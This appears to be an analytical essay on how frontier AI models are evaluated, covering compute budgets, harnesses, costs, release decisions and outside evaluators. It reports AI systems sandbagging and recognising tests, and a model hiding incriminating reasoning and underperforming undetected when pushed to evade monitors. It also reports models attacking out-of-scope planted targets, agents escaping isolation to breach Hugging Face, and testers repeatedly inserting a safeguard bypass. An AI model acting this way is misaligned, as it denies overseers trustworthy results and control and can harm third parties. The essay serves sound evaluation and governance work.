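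Cost-of-pass favours A at $1 and B at $100, as the success rates do. But A's $2.50 is by far the lowest figure in the table, so anyone who can retry cheaply is better off making repeated $1 attempts with A than buying a $100 attempt. Ten $1 attempts with A have a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994), while a single $100 attempt with B costs ten times as much and has a 75% chance of success.

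That reasoning holds only if the user can tell which attempt worked and a failure does no harm. A programmer with a good set of checks meets both conditions, but an attacker may not get a second attempt if the first failure alerts the defenders. OpenAI recommends that testers report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, because a low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can afford to keep trying.

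Cost-of-pass can easily mislead when calculated over a whole benchmark. If a model always solves half the tasks, never solves the other half, and costs $1 per attempt, dividing its average cost by its average score gives $2 per solved task, even though no amount of spending would get it to solve the other half. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the figure for each problem separately and letting a human expert take over wherever that is cheaper. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school pupils, the expected cost was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $10.67 with Llama 3.3 70B, although o3-mini cost more per token. Those are early 2025 prices, but it is still true that a model with a lower price per token can cost more per solved problem.

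### Tokens, money or time

Testers can count tokens exactly, and the count doesn't change when a company changes its prices. But token counts aren't directly comparable across models. Each model has a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the same page may be 1,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 1,300 with another. Processing a token also takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. Some testers count everything the model reads and writes, and others count only what it writes. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one passage and 64,000 total tokens in another.

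Tokenizer differences matter less when the gap between models is large. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of analogue circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Tokenizer differences are unlikely to explain this gap.

METR prefers to measure budgets in money, because it puts people and agents on the same scale and can include costs other than tokens. In most of the NanoGPT runs, 70–90% of the cost was for the chips the agents used to run their experiments, which a chart in tokens would have left out.

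Comparing models by total cost also avoids the common mistake of assuming that a model with a higher price per token costs more to run. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments, compared Kimi K3 with Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness. Kimi K3 had the higher price per token but performed better and cost less overall, partly because it used 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with Sonnet's 0.73 million.

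However, prices are commercial decisions. Suppose two models each use 2 million tokens on a task, but one is priced at $5 per million tokens and the other at $15. The task costs $10 with the first model and $30 with the second. A chart in tokens would place them at the same point, but a chart in dollars would show the second as three times as expensive. If its developer cut the price to $5, its curve would move left without any change in the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a chart in dollars quickly goes out of date. Testers can limit the problem by publishing token counts and the date of the price list, so that readers can recalculate the costs.

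Elapsed time matters to a user who is waiting for an answer or defending a network during an attack. But it depends on how busy the developer's servers are, and it doesn't account for parallel work. Ten copies of a model running for an hour take as long as one copy but cost ten times as much.

Time limits can also make a model fail a task it would have completed with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share was 18% in Google's harness and 68% in Anthropic's, so the same limit was far more restrictive for some combinations of model and harness.

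McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. Evaluators who do this still have to say whether they matched budgets in tokens, dollars or hours. The best practice is to choose the unit that fits the question and also publish the figures for the other two, along with the number of copies of the model that ran at once.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

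Equal compute budgets don't make a comparison fair if the harness suits one model better. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends a different setup for each of three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Suitable setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do this kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could realistically build | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, and why the setup is realistic |
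| Controlled comparison: one model beats another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance | All of those settings, the tokens or cost used, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount | Safeguards switched on, the method of attack, harness, and effort allowed |

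OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as its example of a controlled comparison. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it changed its tasks and testing software, it said so and retested the models.

The trouble with a shared harness is that somebody has to choose it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent reproduces a published paper's results from its code and data. Their results for two models show how much the choice matters:

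| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, shared | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode, shared | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Opus looks almost twice as good as GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 is ahead by one task in each of the other two rows. The harness may not explain all of the change, because the reasoning settings also varied between rows. Still, a tester who used only CORE-Agent would have followed the rule about identical conditions and published a very misleading comparison.

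Giving each model its best harness creates a different problem, because the scores then depend on how much work went into the harness. A large developer can spend months on this, while an outside tester may have a week. The scores are useful to a customer who will buy the model and harness together, but they don't measure the model alone. OpenAI says that a harness built for each task and system would be ideal but is currently impractical.

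OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding tests. Anyone can inspect the software, which is an advantage, but a competitor could reasonably object to having its models compared with OpenAI's in OpenAI's own product. A better design would run every model in at least two shared harnesses and in the one its developer recommends, then publish all the scores so readers can see whether the ranking changes between harnesses.

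Part of the difference in scores between harnesses also comes from the compute budget. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. When they gave the models up to 32 times as long, most of the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly slowed the models down, but at a single time limit this looked like a lack of ability.

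Evaluators also need to test every model on the same version of the tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them for version 2.1. With large budgets, the open model GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the new version and overtook GPT-5.4, which barely improved.

Tests of safeguards need a harness built for attack. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a harness that kept inserting a bypass they had found, even after the model had blocked a request. The bypass worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who entered the same requests one at a time might have found the safeguards adequate. OpenAI says a test with an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger. That is a reasonable concern if the likely attacker is an amateur, but a government's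 hackers can spend much more.

### What evaluators need from developers

Evaluators can draw good capability curves without seeing a company's confidential records, but they need more than an ordinary customer account provides:

- control of the model's reasoning effort, so that they can test more than the default setting
- full token counts, including reasoning that the developer hides from customers and work done by parallel copies of the model
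- prices, including discounts for text the model has already processed
- high rate limits, which determine how many tokens a tester can use per minute
- advice on elicitation from the people who know the model best
- reasoning traces, the model's own record of its working, which help testers to spot cheating
- a fixed version of the model, because a curve is meaningless if the developer updates the model between the cheap runs and the expensive ones
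- money or free tokens.

Rate limits can rule out a large test. A hundred tasks with five attempts each and 10 million tokens per attempt could use up to 5 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, that would take about a week. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a new model, down from weeks. They often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its cap.

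Advice on how to elicit a model's capabilities can also change its results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which summarises earlier work during a long run. An outside evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators this kind of advice and asks those who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex. It has also given METR and Apollo Research reasoning traces since GPT-5.

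A developer that gives these things to its own testers but not to outsiders will tend to get higher scores than the outsiders do, so it shouldn't treat their lower scores as evidence that they are incompetent.

### What the tests cost, and who pays

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 testing agents. This covered 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, with each combination run once. Running each combination eight times to show how reliable the agents are would cost about $320,000.

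| Test | Cost of evaluating one agent once |
|---|---|
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 coding tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
| MLE-Bench, 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench, replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The costs of newer tests fall in the same range. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to make a language model run faster, costs an outside researcher between $70 and $1,650 per agent. The FrontierMath Erdős test would have cost $102,000 if every model had used its full allowance.

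The harness affects the cost of a test as much as the model does. Hugging Face cites one comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups. Testers also can't assume that scores always rise with spending or reasoning effort. On a test of using websites, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. On the academic leaderboard, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons.

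Almost all the cost of a curve comes from its most expensive point. In the invented example, running 100 such tasks five times costs $500 with the $1 budget, $5,000 with the $10 budget and $50,000 with the $100 budget. Testers can avoid paying for the two lower points by running each attempt up to $100 and recording whether the model had succeeded by $1 and by $10. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. METR warns in its note that this shortcut assumes an agent works the same way at every budget. An agent may plan differently with a larger budget, as a person does with more time. Ideally, METR would tell the agent its budget and the scoring rule in advance. It is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

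Some evaluation costs are unrelated to tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

These sums are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model, but not for most outsiders. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. Hugging Face reports that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

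Governments pay for some of this work, and commercial benchmarkers pay from their revenue. Developers often contribute too. METR accepts free tokens, and Buchanan and colleagues thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for their support, along with US government agencies. So university researchers depend partly on companies whose models they rank. Testing with free tokens is much better than no testing, but a public fund that bought tokens at the normal price would give testers the same access without obligation to developers.

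Testers can also save money, though less on agents than on simple question sets. Those question sets are often so repetitive that researchers can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best method that Hugging Face found cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops a run once a statistical model can predict the outcome with high confidence. It greatly reduced the number of steps on three agent benchmarks while preserving success rates and rankings. However, the method learns from other agents' runs, so it could stop a new model that is about to recover from a position in which older models always failed. It is therefore better suited to routine comparisons than to finding the limit of a new model.

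Companies, universities and auditors often pay for nearly identical tests, and most of them publish only the final score. Publishing the complete test logs would save money, because others could use them instead of running the tests again.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

If testers can't afford to run a model at the highest compute budgets, they may try to predict its performance there. Brown suggested this for very large budgets. AISI says it is developing methods for this, but still treats it as an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones.

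The simplest way to predict a model's success rate at a higher budget is to draw a straight line through its low-budget results, with spending on a logarithmic axis. In the invented example, A gained 10 points between $1 and $10, so the line predicts 60% at $100, but the true figure is 55%. B gained 25 points, and the line correctly predicts 75%. The low-budget results don't show which forecast to trust. The line must also fail at high enough budgets, since it predicts an impossible 125% for B at $10,000.

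Forecasts for repeated attempts have a better mathematical basis. If a task has a chance p of being solved on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a benchmark, the forecaster averages this over all the tasks, so the result depends on how p varies between them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that p follows a particular family of distributions and makes more attempts at the harder tasks. It used between 10 and 1,000 attempts to forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts per task, and checked those forecasts against data from 10,000 attempts. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of older methods, some of which were far off.

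Models are hard to compare on tasks they almost never solve. Suppose a model fails a task 16 times in a row. Its chance of success on each attempt might be zero, or it might be 1 in 1,000, in which case it would still fail all 16 attempts 98% of the time. But over 1,000 attempts, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance is 63% likely to succeed at least once, so the difference matters a great deal if an attacker can keep retrying.

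Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If testers make n attempts per task and pool the results, the data determine the success rate for up to n attempts. Beyond n, except in special cases, different success rates fit the same data equally well, and testers can narrow the range only by making more attempts per task, not by adding tasks. Singh and Singh then used published data with 10,000 attempts per problem to test what 16 attempts per problem would have shown about the success rate for 1,000. In four cases, the highest failure rate that fit the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A factor of 100 would mean that the data fit both a 10% failure rate and a 0.1% one.

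With 64 attempts the range became much narrower in some cases, so a practical amount of compute can sometimes fix the problem. The four cases involve old Llama models on mathematics and coding problems, and newer models may behave differently. A good fit to the low-compute data isn't enough to make a forecast reliable. On one set of school mathematics problems, a standard forecasting model underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85, according to one of the two methods Singh and Singh used to estimate the true rate.

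Forecasting one long run requires still more assumptions, because the model builds on its earlier work and later steps may be harder than early ones. The forecaster has to assume that the harness will keep working and that the model won't lose track of the task or find a new approach halfway through. In AISI's hacking tests, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. A tester who stopped below that level would have seen no successes on those tasks, so any forecast for them would have come from the assumptions.

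AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve new tasks. Testers could use the time a skilled person needs for a task to rule out budgets that are far too small before running any tests.

Singh and Singh want reports to separate what testers measured, the range of results that the data allow, and any forecast that depends on a fitted model. Testers should also run a sample of tasks at the full budget, keep those results out of the fit, and publish them beside the forecast. For the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, running ten tasks five times each at $100 per run would cost $5,000, instead of $50,000 for all 100, and would show whether the straight-line forecast had been too optimistic.

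## What a test result can tell a release decision

A score shows how a model did on one test, in one harness, with one compute budget. A developer that wants to cite a low score as a reason for releasing the model has to assume a good deal more. For a hacking test, the full argument would go like this:

1. The test measures the ability that would be dangerous.
2. The model did as well as it can.
3. The testers allowed as much inference compute as an attacker could afford.
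4. The score is below the capability threshold.
5. The safeguards will hold.
6. Releasing the model is therefore acceptable.

If the test, effort and budget are sound and the score is below the threshold, the model lacks the dangerous ability and the safeguards hardly matter. The case for release depends on the safeguards when the score is above the threshold, as it now is for OpenAI's best models. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

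The developer must also decide how much risk is worth taking, which no test can settle. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets the company argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the supporting risk report.

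| Step in the argument | What a benchmark grid shows | What an outside evaluator needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures the dangerous ability | The name of the test | Sample tasks, and experts who know how such an attack works |
| The model did its best | Sometimes the reasoning level, in a footnote | A version without safeguards, elicitation advice and reasoning traces |
| The budget matched an attacker's | Usually nothing | Token counts, and the money and time for long runs |
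| The score is below the threshold | The score, if the test is in the grid at all | The threshold, fixed before the test |
| The safeguards hold | Nothing | Permission to attack them with a custom harness |
| Release is acceptable | Nothing | The developer's reasoning about risks and benefits |

An outside evaluator with good access can check every step except the last, where it can only say whether the developer's reasoning makes sense.

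### Why a high score proves more than a low one

During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and used them in an attack. OpenAI was disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers when it announced the result. Because the model succeeded, anyone judging the result only has to rule out cheating and remembered answers, and doesn't need to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

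A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a test with weak elicitation reveals the ability 30% of the time, and one with strong elicitation reveals it 90% of the time. A model without the ability still passes 2% of the time, through luck or a shortcut.

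| Result | Chance that the model has the ability, weak elicitation | Chance that the model has the ability, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| It passes | 94% | 98% |
| It fails | 42% | 9% |

If a model fails the test under weak elicitation, the probability that it has the ability falls only from 50% to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 42%. A pass is convincing evidence of the ability whether elicitation is weak or careful. Failing a careful test still leaves a 9% probability, which might be too high if the ability is starting a pandemic.

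Irregular's tests of Astra produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The tests were accurate, but they couldn't show that the model lacked the ability that OpenAI's staff found.

A high score proves only the ability that the test measures, so a developer can reasonably treat a result like Astra's in virology as a warning rather than proof.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It tightened security at once and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. The burden belongs there because a model's failure on a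 capability test does little to show that it lacks the capability.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, because failing to find a way around a safeguard doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker needs only one method that works. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits on risky accounts. An evaluator therefore has to attack all the layers together, since the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether the whole system would stop an attacker.

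### How much compute a threshold test should allow

On many tests, a model's score keeps rising with its compute budget, so a model can be below a capability threshold at $10 a task and above it at $10,000. Brown said in the No Priors interview that developers' safety policies mostly don't account for this; they cover what a model can do, but not how much money to spend on finding out. He said some policies handle this better than others, and declined to say whether developers should hold models back because of the problem.

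None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, comes with a compute budget for testing. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific details of the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two of the thresholds do give some idea of the money involved:

- For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the question is whether the model could replace scarce experts for a well-resourced team. The policy's example is a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities.
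- For AI research, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $500 million a year, a model that did their work for $2.5 billion would count, and one that needed $5 billion wouldn't. A dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by automation would also meet the threshold.

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability doesn't specify whether the model may spend $100 or $1 million. In 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves. OpenAI's current revision of the framework is a good opportunity to add budgets. Google DeepMind took cost into account when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's Deep Think mode for cyber risks, but a model card describes past tests and doesn't commit the company to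 a budget for the next model.

A test's budget should depend on how much an attacker could spend. A criminal group with $2 million might spend a tenth of it using a model against one target. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that $200,000 buys 4 billion tokens. The UK institute's largest hacking tests stopped at 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that point. A tester with the same $200,000 who ran 100 tasks with five attempts each would have only $400 per attempt, while the criminals could spend it all on their one target.

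Running a whole benchmark at the attacker's budget would cost far too much, but testers could run a few realistic tasks at that budget and the rest cheaply. OpenAI's long supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system were close to this. For a threshold about helping novices, a budget of a few hundred dollars may be realistic. Prices also fall quickly. If they fell by 90% in a year, the $200,000 attack would cost $20,000, and many more people could afford it. A release decision should therefore consider what attackers will be able to afford while the model is still on sale.

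When a developer can't test with such a budget, it should at least not treat the highest score it saw as the model's limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget. A score known only to be a lower bound can't show that the model is below a threshold, even if the score is far below it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with a good harness and a large budget, testers can get a misleading result if the model underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A model might do this to avoid restrictions, and evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when it is being tested, would help it choose when to do so.

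Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on a test. The model had reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment or lead to unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. OpenAI reports that it still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of a question set and 99.6% on a separate test of strategic deception. But Apollo Research found that in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

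GPT-5.5's correct answers are a reason to trust its scores on capability tests. They are much weaker evidence about its motives, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to behave well. The 0% result suggests that mentions of unlearning and blocked deployment made the model suspicious. If so, GPT-5.5 may not have been suspicious during ordinary capability tests, but it will be hard to learn how it would respond to a real threat of unlearning.

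Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Because of this evaluation awareness, Apollo Research didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still misunderstand the test. Forkast describes another of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, in which a model tried to work out what the testers wanted. In about 70% of those samples, it was completely wrong about which behaviour they were measuring and adopted strategies that didn't work. This is somewhat reassuring for now, though a more capable model would presumably guess better.

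The 52% figure depends on GPT-5.5 having written down its suspicions, and newer models may do this less often. Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to give more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones changed their behaviour without mentioning it.

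Astra's results show a similar trend. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unasked, but it means that finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning is weaker evidence than finding nothing suspicious in GPT-5.5's. In November, the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's successor.

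These findings also affect how to interpret one of OpenAI's best results for Astra. The company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted targets that a model would attack only if it went beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without production safeguards, according to OpenAI's September account, or 48% according to the launch post two days later. Astra never did. It may be better at staying within its limits or at spotting planted targets. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what such tests can show.

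Researchers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. The researchers also examined the models' ability to tell a test from real use and their tendency to do so. Evaluators need to measure both, because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to identify one.

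Another approach is to evaluate models on real work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. OpenAI's card for Astra describes a possible compromise, which is to forecast misbehaviour using simulations based on the company's internal coding traffic. These simulations are only as varied as the work staff have already given to models.

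Ordinary use can also help detect sandbagging. If a model fails a hacking test but fixes equally difficult security flaws for the company's engineers every day, the test result is probably wrong. The developer can make this comparison easily, but an outside evaluator would need to see the engineers' logs.

### How long outside testers get

OpenAI announced on 7 August that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, and it released the model on 3 September. If those tests began after the announcement, the outside testers had at most 27 days. The UK institute didn't finish its tests of longer, independent work. Axios reported that some other testers get only days.

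Developers have competitive reasons to release models quickly. In April 2025, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked a change in OpenAI's framework to growing pressure on AI companies to deploy models fast. A shorter testing period affects outside testers more than it seems to, because they often need the first few days to get the test harness working and learn how the model behaves.

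More money can't fully make up for a short testing period, because a tester can run a hundred attempts at once but the steps within each attempt have to happen in order. A tester who has the model for seven days can't find out what it would do in the second week of a task. Sarah Guo, who interviewed Brown for No Priors, recalled a line from his essay that the only way to truly evaluate an agent on some very long tasks might be to run it for a year. By then the developer would have replaced the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so even a three-month test of the older model would have ended after its successor launched.

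Brown's suggestion of projecting from shorter runs would help, but a projection can't reveal a kind of failure that appears only after a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such failures. A few staff using a model trained for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

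A developer could release long-running agents in stages, perhaps limiting each task to one day at launch and raising the limit after testing longer runs. Users would get most of the benefit immediately, and the public couldn't start runs longer than those already tested. Outside review could also continue after launch. For example, Anthropic asks the reviewers of its risk reports to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. But it publishes these reports every three to six months rather than before each release, so these reviews are too slow to inform most launches.

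### Harm before release

A model can do harm before its developer decides whether to release it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which even a perfect release decision could not have prevented. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could fully test their cyber abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

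OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating the model's abilities. Underestimating a model can make a release unsafe by seeming to justify lighter protections, and here the same mistake had already done harm inside the company. OpenAI later found in retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which were stronger than those on its own test agents, would have prevented the break-in.

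This is a strong argument for testing models before staff use them widely, and for putting safeguards around dangerous tests. OpenAI has moved in that direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a new system that monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning involving tools, on models at least as capable as Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, which is a lot for a company short of chips. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document why each frontier run of reinforcement learning is safe to continue.

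Published policies cover internal use less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. Anthropic's policy covers any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic judges such a model to be much riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement. But its staff may have been using the model for some time before it makes that judgement.

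METR has proposed three studies it could carry out with developers, none of which depends on a release. The first would examine past incidents and whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, the second whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and the third how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

Internal use is also a good test if the developer keeps it small. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model because a few people were using it under observation, and the company could withdraw access immediately. A rule banning internal use until all tests were complete would have delayed that discovery.

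Release is still when the most people gain access to a model, including people who want to do harm. A company knows its employees and can stop an internal run, but it knows much less about millions of customers and can't take back an attack tool or laboratory instructions that one of them has saved. How reversible a release is depends on its form. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because the model ran on servers it controlled, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them.

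A release can also change what other companies do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections. One developer's poor decision could therefore lower the standard for the next, a risk that internal use doesn't create in the same way. Developers need to test a model seriously before broad internal use, with attention to what it might do on its own, and again before release, with attention to what outsiders might do with it.

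## Are outside evaluators independent, and do their findings change anything?

Outside testing makes a release safer only if somebody acts on the bad results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded to outside evaluations. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026.

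### What happened to the adverse findings

The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning they were test results about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible hazard of a kind that developers' safety frameworks cover. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific change in proportion to the finding, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to publicly credit the outside finding.

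| Category | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 211 | 19% of all 1,120 |
| Significant risk | 179 | 85% of the adverse findings |
| Significant risk, with a documented company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Significant risk, without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |
| Adverse, and taken up in policy | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Adverse, and followed by binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on without saying so. For example, a university team might show that a model gives detailed help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the developer retrains the model because of this finding, but its next system card says only that refusals have improved, the researchers counting responses would have to record none. Developers can have decent reasons for not announcing a fix, since doing so may alert attackers to a weakness in older versions that people still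 use. A developer may also have found the same problem itself, or have replaced the model before the outside report came out.

The count also leaves out what evaluators tell companies in private. In August 2026, the auditing institute AVERI reported on its double-blind test of Google's Gemini, in which Google never saw the questions. According to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers alone and gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. If Google changed something as a result, outsiders could not count either the finding or the change.

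The policy figures have a similar weakness, because legislators can be influenced by years of test results without citing them. Defenders of outside evaluation often say it helped get AI laws passed. Still, one binding action out of 211 adverse findings is very little.

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. This is a fair reading, and the companies could easily improve the evidence by publishing a short answer to each serious finding. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American air-crash investigators have one such procedure. They can't force the Department of Transportation to adopt their safety recommendations,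 but the department must answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to trace an evaluator's influence, even when much more is public. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its own research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

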